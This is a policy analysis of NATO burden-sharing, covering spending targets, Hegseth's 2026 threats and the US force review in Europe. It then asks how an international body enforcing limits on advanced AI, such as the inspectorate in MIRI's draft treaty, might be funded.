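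Public spending targets also benefit arms manufacturers. Rutte said in March 2026 that companies had long wanted ten years of certainty about funding before opening new production lines, and now had it. Unlike a secret list of targets, a public commitment to reach 3.5 percent by 2035 can give them some of that confidence.

The Spanish government objects that rapid spending increases push up prices. It reports that weapons and ammunition prices have risen by more than 20 percent since 2022 in countries with comparable data, twice the increase for manufactured goods overall. This is a real problem, but too small to cancel the increase in budgets. If other prices rose in line with those of manufactured goods, allies would get about 8 percent less equipment for the same inflation-adjusted money. Equipment makes up about a third of defence spending, so the loss would be under 3 percent of the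 total, while the European allies and Canada raised their spending by 54 percent after inflation between 2022 and 2025.

### Combining money and capabilities

NATO already combines the two measures to some extent. The equipment guideline limits how much of a budget can go on pay and pensions, and the annual plans for reaching 3.5 percent are supposed to fund the capability targets. But there is no public measure of results.

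Colom suggests several measures that would be more useful than spending alone: whether equipment arrives on time, how fast a country refills its stockpiles, how much of its equipment is available for use, and how quickly new money improves its forces. These are easier to compare than whole armies. If half of one ally's fighter jets can fly on a given day and three quarters of another's can, the first has a maintenance problem that doesn't show up in its budget.

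The Atlantic Council proposes a shared list of what counts towards the 1.5 percent, common reporting standards and tests of whether a project improves military readiness. It would also bring some of this spending into NATO's defence planning and pay for large multinational projects through the NATO Security Investment Programme. The programme's committees would then review each of those projects, which would make false claims harder but could add years of delay.

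NATO could also publish a short result for each ally, such as the share of its capability targets that are on schedule. It would have to withhold the details, since they could show an enemy which countries are short of missiles. But Sánchez announced Spain's rank to the press, so a summary can hardly be too secret to release. The greater risk is that governments would press NATO's assessors for better grades, as they already have reason to do in private, and might resist difficult targets more strongly if failure became public.

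With such a result, the allies could keep 3.5 percent as the normal requirement but let a country spend less as long as NATO found that its forces were arriving on time. A country that fell behind would have to return to the spending target. This would reward efficient governments while leaving the assessment of their progress to NATO.

Spain's arrangement resembles this, with the 2029 review as the test. But the letters do not specify how many targets Spain would have to miss for its calculation to count as wrong, or what Spain would then have to do. If NATO finds a serious shortfall in 2029, Spain can blame late deliveries or ask for more time, and Rutte's letter gives the other allies no agreed way to make Spain spend more.

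## Can pressure or penalties make allies pay?

NATO has no formal way to punish a member that misses a spending target. The United States can apply pressure on its own by paying less into the shared budgets, moving its troops, or casting doubt on its promise to defend an ally. In June 2026 it threatened both to pay less and to move troops.

### What NATO itself can do

None of the treaty's fourteen articles provides for fines, lost votes or expulsion. Article 13 covers only members that choose to leave, which they can do on a year's notice. By contrast, under Article 19 of the United Nations Charter, a country that owes two years of contributions normally loses its vote in the General Assembly.

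International law allows the parties to a treaty to suspend a member that has seriously broken it, if all the others agree. Missing a spending pledge would hardly qualify, because the pledge is not in the North Atlantic Treaty and Article 3 sets no spending level. The allies would also find it hard to introduce penalties now, since any government that expected to be penalised could refuse its consent.

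That leaves publicity and persuasion. NATO publishes each ally's spending, allies examine each other's annual plans, and the secretary general can criticise a government in public or in private. Before the Ankara summit in July 2026, a reporter asked Rutte what would happen to members without a clear plan. He said that if one or two still needed convincing, "we have ways to do that", but did not elaborate (Cook and Fraser, 2026, *NATO chief demands allies present credible plans to reach defense spending targets*).

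Embarrassment has its limits. Czech Prime Minister Andrej Babiš openly announced in June that his country would miss 2 percent for a second year.

### The speech of 18 June 2026

Before the meeting of defence ministers at NATO headquarters, Hegseth praised the countries that were keeping their promises and spoke of "friends being honest with friends". Hürriyet Daily News' *Pete Hegseth hails defense progress by NATO allies* predicted that his warm tone would reassure them.

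In the meeting he called NATO a "paper tiger" and described some allies' conduct over the Iran war as "shameful". He said that American payments into common funding would be "contingent on other countries meeting their defense spending targets" and would fall where allies did not spend "with urgency". He also announced a review of US forces in Europe, to last up to six months, which "some countries will fail". These last remarks appear in the Department of War's *War Department Review to Ensure 'NATO 3.0' Becomes Europe-Led Defense Alliance* (2026). (The Trump administration uses that name for the Department of Defense.)

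The review was about more than money. Hegseth wanted Europe to take the lead in its own defence, American forces to be available elsewhere, and firm guarantees that they could use European bases and airspace. The last demand arose from the Iran war, when Italy refused to let American bombers land in Sicily and Spain closed its bases and airspace to aircraft involved in the fighting.

Hegseth did not explain how the threat to common funding would work, and he named no target, deadline or amount. The allies have until 2035 to reach 3.5 percent of GDP, and the United States itself spends about 3.2 percent, although he promised that it would exceed NATO's standards with a defence budget of $1.5 trillion in 2027.

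The Pentagon had already begun to reduce its forces in Europe. It withdrew a brigade from Romania in 2025, and shortly before the speech it cut the number of tanker aircraft, fighters and bombers it would send to NATO in a crisis, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Launches Review of US Military Presence in Europe*. In May 2026 about 4,000 soldiers due to go to Poland stayed in Texas. Officials also said about 5,000 would leave Germany, after President Trump and Chancellor Friedrich Merz quarrelled over Iran.

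### The response, and the Ankara summit

Rachel Ellehuus, a former senior US adviser at NATO who now heads the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, called the speech "protection racket framing". She told Lorne Cook of the Associated Press that the military should position forces according to threats and plans. Using them as a reward or punishment, she said, signals to adversaries that American commitments "have a price tag".

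Allied ministers were more careful. Germany's Boris Pistorius said that Europeans could make up for much of what the Americans pulled out, "but we need a little more time", as DW reported. He called it dangerous to withdraw forces quickly before anyone knew when others could replace them. Rutte said NATO was in a good position and that the United States would still do everything it could in a major war.

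Some of the sharpest resistance came from Washington. Republican leaders of the armed services committees in Congress complained that the Pentagon had not consulted them about earlier troop cuts. Members of both parties wrote a requirement for at least 76,000 US troops in Europe into the draft defence bill for fiscal 2027. John R. Deni's commentary *Troop cuts in Europe* (2026) objected that the United States could use troop reductions to bargain with Russia, and risked getting nothing in return for them.

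The allies avoided the open argument they had feared at the Ankara summit on 7 and 8 July. Trump attacked Spain's defence spending beforehand and renewed his threat to take Greenland, then spoke of "love" and "unity" at the end, according to ICDS's *NATO After Ankara* (2026). The leaders declared an "ironclad commitment" to Article 5, but Trump avoided a direct question about whether the United States would come to its allies' aid.

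### The review since July

Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Begins Review of Force Presence in Europe* (2026) reported that the review formally began on 27 July. The six months would end on 18 December 2026 if counted from the speech, or in late January 2027 if counted from the formal start.

In August the Pentagon sent European allies a short questionnaire about military spending, the arms industry, what each country could contribute to joint operations, and the conditions it would set for American use of its bases and airspace. All the recipients answered within a few weeks, according to *'European Hunger Games'*, a Newsweek article by Ellie Cook (2026). Several European sources told Cook that the Pentagon could easily have obtained the same information through NATO. The questionnaire may have served partly to make governments plead their case.

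Eastern allies competed for American troops. Poland and Romania each argued that they were the best place to station them, and Estonia competed with Lithuania, another Baltic state. Several eastern countries said their defence spending made them more deserving than others. Vytautas Leškevičius, a former Lithuanian ambassador to NATO, had warned in May that such competition was a "deeply unhealthy habit" and compared it to *The Hunger Games*.

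General Alexus Grynkewich, who commands both US forces in Europe and NATO's operations, gave the Pentagon several options for US troop levels in Europe. Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026) cites an NBC report that some of these options would remove between a third and a half of the roughly 80,000 troops there. By December, European officials had heard rumours of a smaller cut.

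Congress had already set a floor of 76,000 troops, which would allow a cut of only about 4,000. But Großwald points out that the provision applies to funds for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September.

The Pentagon had published no conclusions by 1 December 2026. Hegseth was due to receive recommendations that day, but officials in Europe expected a delay, and it was unclear whether he already had them.

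### What happened to the money

Hegseth threatened to pay less while his department's request to pay more was before Congress. The figures below come from the Department of War's *Overview* (2026) of its fiscal 2027 budget, except the 2026 figure for the NSIP, which is the sum Congress enacted.

| American payment | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, requested | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO Military Budget | $660.6 million | $756.7 million | 15% |
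| NSIP | $481.8 million | $604.3 million | 25% |
| Total | $1,142.4 million | $1,361.0 million | 19% |

These sums are larger than 14.9 percent of the two NATO budgets, perhaps partly because of the older cost shares on unfinished projects.

The document is dated 20 April, eight weeks before the speech, so the request is not evidence that Hegseth ignored his own threat. The Department attributed the increases to earlier promises, including the allies' 2022 decision to raise common funding and a 2023 agreement to adjust contributions for inflation.

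The American decision five weeks after the speech is more revealing. On 22 July, the American representative could have blocked the higher ceilings for 2027 that NATO announced that day, but let the North Atlantic Council approve them. This committed the United States to a higher bill at its current share.

The House's bill provided $482 million for the NSIP, the same as in 2026 and $122 million below the request, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The reasons for the lower figure were unrelated to the speech. During the debate in May, one member objected that European allies "disproportionately fund this program" and that the United States should be strengthening deterrence with them, according to the Congressional Record (2026). The House passed the bill the next day by 400 to 15, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported.

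That figure may change in negotiations with the Senate. A year earlier, the House version included only $293.4 million for the NSIP, but the final law provided the full $481.8 million the administration wanted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Military Construction Appropriations*.

The Military Budget payment is part of the separate defence bill, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version of that bill only on 16 November. Meanwhile, a stopgap law funds federal agencies at 2026 levels until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). The law presumably holds both payments at last year's rate.

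By early December, Hegseth's threat had led to no visible cut. The fiscal 2028 budget request, due in early 2027, will be the first his department has prepared since the threat. If Congress does provide the money for 2027, US law limits the administration's power to withhold it.

### Why a cut in common funding is a weak penalty

An American threat to withdraw from common funding would give a low-spending ally little reason to raise its defence budget, because even a complete withdrawal would add little to that ally's bill. At the 2027 ceiling, the United States would owe about €969 million. If it paid nothing and the other 31 members covered the gap in proportion to their cost shares, an ally with a 2 percent share would pay about €23 million more. Belgium, by comparison, would have to spend an extra $10.3 billion a year to reach 3.5 percent of GDP.

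The penalty would also fall on the wrong countries. If two allies had equal cost shares, one that already spent 5 percent of GDP on defence would pay the same extra €23 million as one that spent 2 percent. If the allies did not cover the gap, NATO would have to postpone work on depots, fuel tanks and communications, much of it in the eastern countries that spend the most.

American forces would suffer too, because the NSIP is, according to the Department's budget document, "a key funding source for infrastructure to support U.S. forces in Europe". The United States would also fall into arrears while accusing others of not paying.

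The threat might still have some effect as a signal of American anger. Its direct financial force is close to nothing.

### Moving troops

Troops give an American government more leverage because it can withdraw them from one country while keeping them in another. A base gives its host some benefits that other allies do not share. The host may be safer because an attack on it would probably kill Americans, and the soldiers spend money nearby. That is why Lithuania and Estonia compete for troops even though the alliance promises to defend both.

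But the countries that most want American soldiers are mostly near Russia and already spend heavily. Slovenia, which NATO expects to spend only about 1.6 percent of GDP in 2026, has no large American base to lose. Most American troops in Europe are in Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, where they also serve American purposes elsewhere. More than 20 American bombers were at one British base at the time of Hegseth's speech. Closing such a base to punish the host would make the next operation in the Middle East harder.

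The effect of withdrawing soldiers also depends on where they go. Moving a brigade from Germany to Poland could punish one government and reward another without weakening the alliance, and might even strengthen it. But sending the brigade home weakens deterrence for all 32 members, including those that met every target.

Troop moves will raise spending only if governments also believe that spending more will protect them from losing troops. The decisions so far give them little reason to believe this. Poland lost a planned deployment in a year when it was spending about 4.7 percent of GDP on defence. Trump ordered the cut in Germany after a quarrel about Iran, while German spending was rising quickly. An ally that reaches 3.5 percent could still fail a review that also covers access to its bases.

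American officials say they want to shift military resources to the Pacific. If so, many of the troops may leave Europe whatever the allies do. Europeans would then need to spend more to replace them, but no ally would be rewarded for complying, because complying would not prevent the withdrawal.

### Making protection conditional

An American president's strongest threat is to leave an ally undefended. Trump has made this threat against members he thought were not doing enough. The threat is powerful because a government that doubts American protection has less reason to free-ride.

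Russia hears the same threat, which can weaken deterrence. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 by seizing some territory if the United States stayed out, and lose 30 if the United States fought. Attacking is worthwhile only if the attacker puts the chance of American intervention below 25 percent. If a president's remarks lower that estimate from 90 to 60 percent, allies may spend more and deterrence still holds, but a drop from 30 to 20 percent makes an attack worthwhile.

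European rearmament makes this less dangerous. If stronger local forces halved the attacker's gain to 5, the threshold would fall to about 14 percent. But new forces take years to build, which is why Pistorius asked for time, and a president can create doubt in an afternoon. Nobody in Washington or Brussels knows what estimate Moscow is using.

### Did the pressure work?

Two examples support the view that American pressure works. The allies adopted the Hague commitment largely to meet Trump's demands. In 2026, after the Pentagon cut the forces it had promised for a crisis, other allies offered units to replace them. By mid-July they had filled almost 90 percent of the gap in air defence, according to NATO officials cited by ICDS.

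This is good evidence that allies respond when the United States actually withdraws something. It is weaker evidence that their total strength increases, because a government can assign an existing air defence battery to NATO's plans without buying a new one.

The effect of the June speech on budgets is much harder to see. Rutte's figure of almost 20 percent growth was for 2025, before Hegseth made any threat in Brussels. European leaders were already working on air defence, drones and arms production, and Lorne Cook wrote that Hegseth was in essence telling them what they knew. Cook saw little more they could do quickly, apart from giving the United States freer use of their bases.

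Governments that want to spend more may also be unable to find the money. Britain's defence secretary, John Healey, resigned in June, saying the government was unwilling to spend enough. American threats would probably not have persuaded the British treasury any more than a cabinet resignation. Spain has kept to its limit of 2.1 percent, even though Trump threatened to cut off trade over Spain's refusal to open its bases.

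The damage to trust is real but equally hard to measure. ICDS argues that European allies now need to be able to act through NATO without an American veto when the United States will not take part. It also thinks they have become more confident about "brushing aside" Trump's excesses, which suggests that repeated threats lose some of their force. European allies may trust Washington less, but they still want its protection. Every European country that received the Pentagon's questionnaire filled it in, and several asked for more American troops.

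Higher European spending fits both accounts, because a government might raise its budget either to keep the Americans in Europe or because it expects them to leave. The outcome of the force review should affect which motive prevails. If high spenders gain troops and low spenders lose them, governments will have some reason to think that paying more secures American support. If the cuts instead reflect the quarrel over Iran, governments will have more reason to prepare to do without that support.

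## Which way of paying would suit joint enforcement of AI limits?

No international body enforces limits on advanced AI, and no group of states has agreed to set one up. Researchers have drafted rules for such a body. The most detailed draft has fifteen articles and specifies in one sentence who would pay for the body's regular budget.

### Who pays in the proposals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's plan for a treaty led by the United States and China.

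Members would ban the largest training runs, the computations that produce a new AI model. Training needs specialised chips, so inspectors would mainly watch the chips. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree on every decision. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. Only the council's members would have to pay for the regular budget, through assessed contributions on a scale they set themselves.

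MIRI's arrangement is much narrower than NATO's common funding, which all 32 allies pay into. One advantage is that the states that pay also control the spending. But a rich country with few chips would get the protection for free, and Scher and colleagues do not discuss why it should.

The draft also lets members sabotage or attack a data centre as a last resort. It does not specify who would pay for this, so the attacking state presumably would, as allies pay for their own part in a NATO operation.

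MIRI's *Summary* (2026) mentions that the council sets budgets but leaves out who funds them. Neither document estimates the total cost.

An estimate would be hard to make now. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reviewed methods for checking compliance, drew on interviews with 18 experts, and concluded that researchers had yet to examine many questions of implementation in any detail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that many of the ideal technologies are not ready, but that physical access to data centres can often replace them. If so, most of the money for an agreement signed soon would go to inspectors, and more could go to equipment under a later one.

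Some researchers have proposed that states build advanced AI together instead. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a plain-English draft treaty for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most mental work. Members of a joint project could get something for their money that non-members lack, as the owners of NATO's shared C-17s do. An agreement that only limits AI offers its members less of this exclusive benefit, which makes free-riding more tempting.

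### The work that would need money

The next table lists the main tasks in MIRI's draft. The draft names a payer only for the regular budget and does not specify which inspections that budget covers, so most of the last column is inferred from who would have to do the work.

| Task | What the draft requires | Likely payer |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | A technical body with seven divisions under a director-general | Executive Council members |
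| Inspectors | American and Chinese approval, on site, of medium-sized training runs; up to 20 short-notice inspections in each country a year | Unclear |
| Chip registers | A list of each country's large clusters within 120 days, and updates every 90 days | Each member |
| Data-centre monitoring | Continuous checks, for example with inspectors, cameras and power meters | Unclear |
| Verification research | Better monitoring technology, which the technical body develops and members "support" | Left to a future annex |
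| Research controls | A national agency that keeps in touch with researchers and penalises forbidden work | Each member |
| Export controls | Tracking of new chips from the factory to a declared data centre; almost no sales to non-members | Each member, with the technical body |
| Intelligence | Separate American and Chinese efforts to detect cheating | The United States and China |
| Payments to chip owners | Optional purchase of chips, or cheap electricity for owners who move them | Each member |

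At the 2025 price, buying 10,000 H100s from the owners of small clusters would cost about $310 million. Governments could avoid most such payments because the draft lets private owners keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, and the owner of a small cluster could move it to a monitored building and use it remotely.

Monitoring could also become more expensive over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year and to fewer than two after two years. Inspectors would then have far more sites to find and visit. This is one reason the draft restricts research as well as training.

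### What similar work costs

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons, is the closest existing model. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports that members owed the agency €124.2 million. That was nearly a third of what it had charged them for 2025, so the full charge must have been somewhat over €370 million.

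Inspection costs less than the IAEA's whole regular budget, because nuclear verification is only one of several major programmes in it. According to Scher and colleagues, the agency monitors more than 700 facilities using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Even if the whole regular budget went on inspections, it would come to only about €530,000 per facility.

An AI inspectorate would probably cost more per site, because MIRI's draft calls for continuous monitoring, at first by inspectors with ongoing access to the chips. Suppose 200 data centres each had two American and two Chinese inspectors, or 800 people in all. At $450,000 a year per person, including equipment and support, they would cost $360 million, or roughly €300 million. The numbers of data centres and inspectors are invented, but the cost per person is realistic for this kind of work in the United States.

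It comes from the enforcement unit of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of advanced chips. The unit has $122 million and 299 posts in fiscal 2026. The administration has asked for $301 million and 669 posts in 2027, according to Kessler's testimony to Congress, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). Kessler, who runs the bureau, described its enforcement resources as "spread too thin".

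Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027* reported that the whole bureau has a budget of $235 million for 2026 and has requested $450 million for 2027. A Senate bill that is not yet law would provide $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. So the United States alone already spends more than half as much on export controls as the IAEA charges all its members, and its government considers this far too little. BIS also controls many goods that have nothing to do with AI.

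GAO found that the bureau's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, but that the bureau had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed. Its requests are therefore only a rough guide to what enforcement needs.

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new enforcement agents at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). BIS did impose $324 million in penalties in 2025, against $16 million the year before. But the total depends on a few large cases, such as a $252 million settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials. If fines deter companies from breaking the rules, the income will also fall, so an inspectorate that depended on fines would lose funding as it succeeded. Its inspectors would also have a financial reason to find violations.

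### Late payers

An international inspectorate can have an agreed budget and still run short of cash. The EU warned of a "serious liquidity risk" at the IAEA because of unpaid contributions. In another statement, EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency*, the EU complained that more than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid.

Other shared budgets are also under pressure. The United Nations' regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, $270 million less than in 2025, and almost a fifth of its staff posts are being cut, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*.

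Late payment would be more dangerous under MIRI's financing rule because only two governments would pay. If the United States and China paid half each and one of them was a year late, the technical body would lose half its income for that year. These two governments would also have the most to hide if they cheated.

Voluntary money can fill some gaps, but it is less dependable. In EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5*, the EU complains that the IAEA's nuclear security work relies too much on funding from outside the regular budget. In the same statement, the EU expects the inspectors to need more money because the amount of nuclear material they supervise keeps growing. The number of AI chips is growing too, so an AI inspectorate with a frozen budget would soon check a smaller share of them.

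### Chip controls that one country pays for

The United States already enforces some limits on access to AI chips at its own expense. Its export controls kept Chinese companies from freely buying the most advanced American chips, but those companies could still rent time on them in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes that gap.

Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s, or 47 times the size of cluster that MIRI wants to monitor.

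The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks buyers there might pass them on. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

American taxpayers pay the officials who review the licences and investigate violations. Chip makers and data-centre operators around the world pay for the checks on their customers. Other governments don't help fund the American officials and have no vote on the rule, although it affects what they can build.

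National enforcement is fast because it doesn't need another government's consent, but national policy can change just as quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the system, and the November rule formally repealed most of it.

The rule is only a partial example of enforcing AI limits because it does not restrict what American companies may train. It is meant to stop foreign customers from getting around existing restrictions on American technology, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Governments will often pay for controls on a rival because they benefit directly, but they have less reason to pay for controls on their own companies.

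### Matching tasks to ways of paying

NATO's three channels suggest a way to divide the work of joint enforcement. None of the AI proposals divides its tasks this way, so matching tasks to channels is an inference from how the channels work in NATO.

**Common funding suits neutral inspection** because every member benefits from knowing that the others are complying, and the results are more credible if no single government pays the inspectors. The shared budget should cover the secretariat, the inspectors, their equipment in data centres and the central chip register.

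This matters most to countries outside the Executive Council. The United States and China would each gather their own intelligence and receive everything the technical body learns. Brazil or India could not easily do the same, and would have to trust an inspectorate that two other governments fund and control. Smaller members could reasonably offer to pay a modest share of the cost in return for more access to the results.

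NATO's consensus rule would be riskier for an AI inspectorate than it is for NATO, because a government that planned to cheat could weaken the inspectorate by refusing to approve its budget. Members could prevent this by agreeing in advance that the previous year's budget, adjusted for inflation, continues until they adopt a new one. A cash reserve of several months' spending would protect against late payment.

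**Opt-in pooling suits expensive tools that only some members can build or use.** One example is a chip with built-in, tamper-resistant hardware that reports the chip's activity. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one that could withstand skilled attackers would take two to five years to develop. The few countries with large chip industries could start without waiting for the rest, as the members of NATO's aircraft groups did.

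Those countries would probably have to accept some free-riding, since the technology only helps the agreement if other members install it. Charging by use would work better for shared data centres. A small country could keep its chips in a monitored building abroad and pay for the space, electricity and inspection it used, much as Estonia pays for 45 hours of C-17 flights.

**Each member would pay for its own export controls and company inspections.** These tasks depend on customs officers, prosecutors and courts, whose legal powers states rarely give to an international body. Intelligence agencies would also stay under national control, because governments are unwilling to reveal their sources.

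These duties should specify results rather than spending. A member could promise to register every large cluster, inspect a certain number of sites and answer the technical body within five days. The other members would learn little from a promise to spend a share of GDP, since a country with three data centres may need to spend only a small fraction of what a country with three hundred needs to.

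### Three states and €300 million

Any shared budget still needs a formula for what each state pays. Suppose states A, B and C have to fund an inspection budget of €300 million. A has most of the income and most of the chips, B is fairly rich but has few chips, and C is the poorest but has many data centres.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of income | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Share of computing capacity | 80% | 5% | 15% |
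| Payment by income | €180 million | €90 million | €30 million |
| Payment by computing capacity | €240 million | €15 million | €45 million |
| Payment by a mixed formula | €220 million | €40 million | €40 million |

The case for charging states by income is that income measures ability to pay, and that people in all three states are safer if nobody builds a dangerous system. Computing capacity better measures how much work each state creates for the inspectors. But if states are charged by computing capacity, C pays nine times as large a share of its income as B does, which C's voters may find hard to accept.

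The mixed formula divides the budget by purpose. The states split the €100 million for the secretariat and research according to income, and the €200 million for work in data centres according to computing capacity. B and C then pay the same amount, because B is richer but C has more to inspect.

MIRI's financing rule would almost remove the dispute over the formula. If A and C formed the Executive Council, A would pay €257 million if shares were based on income or €253 million if they were based on computing capacity, and C would pay the rest. The choice of formula would change each bill by less than €5 million. But B would pay nothing, despite having 30 percent of the income.

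Charging by computing capacity also rewards a state for hiding chips, which is much easier than hiding national income. If C concealed a third of its capacity, its declared share would fall from 15 to 10.5 percent and it would save about €13 million a year. That is small compared with what C would risk if inspectors found out, but a payment formula should not reward cheating at all. The technical body could reduce the problem by calculating each state's share from manufacturers' sales records instead of the state's own declaration.

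### Which formula would survive a veto

A formula also affects how large a budget the states will accept. As in the earlier model of NATO, each state prefers the budget at which its benefit from one more euro equals the part of that euro it pays. Assume that €300 million is the best budget for the three states together, that each further euro is worth less than the one before, and that every state has a veto.

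If the benefits are proportional to income, all three would accept €300 million if they paid by income. If they paid by computing capacity instead, A would want €225 million, and C would veto anything above €200 million because it would be paying 15 percent of the cost for 10 percent of the benefit.

The benefits might instead be proportional to computing capacity. States with many chips may value inspection most because they fear each other's secret projects. If states paid by income, B would then pay 30 percent of the cost for 5 percent of the benefit, and would veto anything above €50 million.

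In this example, charging by computing capacity by mistake costs the inspectorate a third of its budget, and charging by income by mistake costs it five sixths. The mixed formula falls in between, with a budget of €225 million in one case and about €113 million in the other. These results depend on the invented shares, but they show that NATO's practice of charging mainly by income is not necessarily the safe choice, especially if a rich member with few chips has a veto.

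Another objection to charging by computing capacity is that the limits would already cost A the most, because its companies would have to give up the most profitable training runs. A could argue that it was already paying in lost income and should not also pay 80 percent of the inspectors' bill. The other states could answer that most of the danger comes from A's data centres. NATO's formula does not help settle this, because an ally does not have to give up an industry to join.

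### Paying for the weakest jurisdiction

Enforcement of AI limits is largely a weakest-link good, because companies and smugglers can move to whichever country polices its data centres least. It therefore needs a different kind of spending target from NATO's.

Suppose C needs to spend €20 million a year to police its data centres properly, but its government is willing to spend only €5 million. If A spends an extra €15 million on its own enforcement, the gap in C remains, even though total spending rises as much as if A had given C the money. Both would count equally towards a target for total spending. A shared budget that paid C's missing €15 million would close the gap.

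American chip controls show the same weakness. In May, officials issued guidance that Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries also need licences, after questions about whether firms operating in places like Malaysia had obtained advanced chips (Quartz, 2026). Prosecutors have also charged three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia, according to Kessler. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

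The United States is responding partly by paying for enforcement abroad. BIS wants to increase its overseas staff from 25 officials to 65. But officials from one powerful country will not be welcome everywhere. They also have no authority to search a Malaysian warehouse, so funding Malaysia's own customs service might achieve more.

NATO's common funding already helps its eastern members in this way. It pays only for what goes "over and above" a country's own needs, and the same rule could apply to AI enforcement. A country with few AI companies gains little from a costly chip-inspection service, so most of that service would qualify for common funding.

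Governments might neglect enforcement to get the subsidy. The fund could limit this by requiring the host country to pay a fixed share of the cost and by paying only for posts the country has filled. It should also give priority to places where many chips are arriving, because a country with 50,000 unregistered chips is a much greater risk than one with 50.

Money will not help if a government is unwilling to allow inspections. The IAEA (2026) reports that it stopped all its inspections on the ground in Iran in February 2026. It had a budget and trained inspectors, but inspectors also need access. If a government refuses access, the agreement would have to rely on sanctions, export controls and intelligence.

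The problem is easier to manage because a few companies dominate chip production. According to Scher and colleagues, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Two or three companies dominate the market for a special type of memory that AI chips need. Monitoring these companies would stop many chips from reaching a badly policed country. Members should probably pay for this monitoring first, although it would not help them find chips that smugglers have already moved, and China is developing its own supply chain.

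### The case against NATO as a model

The most serious objection is that NATO's members are allies. They pay for defence against an outside threat and mostly trust each other's figures. The United States and China would join an AI agreement to restrain each other, and each would want to see the other's data centres while revealing as little as possible about its own.

Older arms control treaties were designed for this kind of distrust. The American-Soviet treaties on nuclear missiles made each side responsible for its own verification, as Scher and colleagues note. MIRI takes its precedents mainly from these treaties, the IAEA and the ban on chemical weapons, which are better guides than NATO to how rivals can inspect each other. NATO is more useful for working out how many members can share costs, which a treaty between two states hardly needs to settle.

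NATO has also had a dominant payer, the United States, with its own reasons to provide much of the defence whatever the others did. An AI agreement might have no such payer. The United States and China could each refuse to pay more than the other, and neither would want to fund an inspectorate that its rival could block. They would be more like the six equal allies in the earlier example, which fell far short of what they needed.

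Armies also serve national purposes, which limits free-riding in NATO. Checks on domestic AI companies have fewer national benefits, though they could help a government protect its companies' secrets or prevent cyberattacks. A country would probably put less into these checks voluntarily than into its own defence.

Many of the experts also work for private companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. An inspectorate would have to recruit from this small group and compete with the companies' salaries. BIS has asked for $11.7 million for 38 engineers and technical experts. That is about $308,000 each, including costs besides salary, and may not be enough to attract the best candidates.

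Members could also cover part of the cost by charging data-centre operators an inspection fee, based, for example, on the number of chips they own. NATO has no comparable source of money. A fee would spare taxpayers some of the cost and make the largest users of chips pay most, but governments would need to collect it and pass it to the inspectorate, so that the inspectorate did not depend on the companies it was checking.

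Secrecy makes it harder to judge whether the money is well spent, as it does with NATO's capability targets. Under MIRI's draft, the results of tests on AI models would be secret by default. Parliaments funding the inspections would find it hard to tell whether a year without any reported violation meant that everyone had complied or that the inspectors had missed something. Without revealing its findings, the technical body could still publish how many sites it had inspected and how quickly it had gained access.

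NATO's common funding procedures would also be too slow for enforcing AI limits. MIRI's draft lets the director-general change some limits immediately for up to thirty days, because a new training method could make the old ones useless. The budget would need similar flexibility, for example through an emergency fund that the director-general could draw on before the council met.

These objections apply most strongly to copying NATO's spending targets. Two percent of GDP made some sense as a measure of effort because almost every ally needed an army and most had neglected theirs. In AI enforcement, money is probably not the main obstacle. Even the invented budget of €300 million is less than 6 percent of what NATO's allies pay into common funding in 2026. A government that paid its full share but kept one large data centre secret would contribute less to enforcement than one that paid nothing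 but opened all its data centres to inspection.
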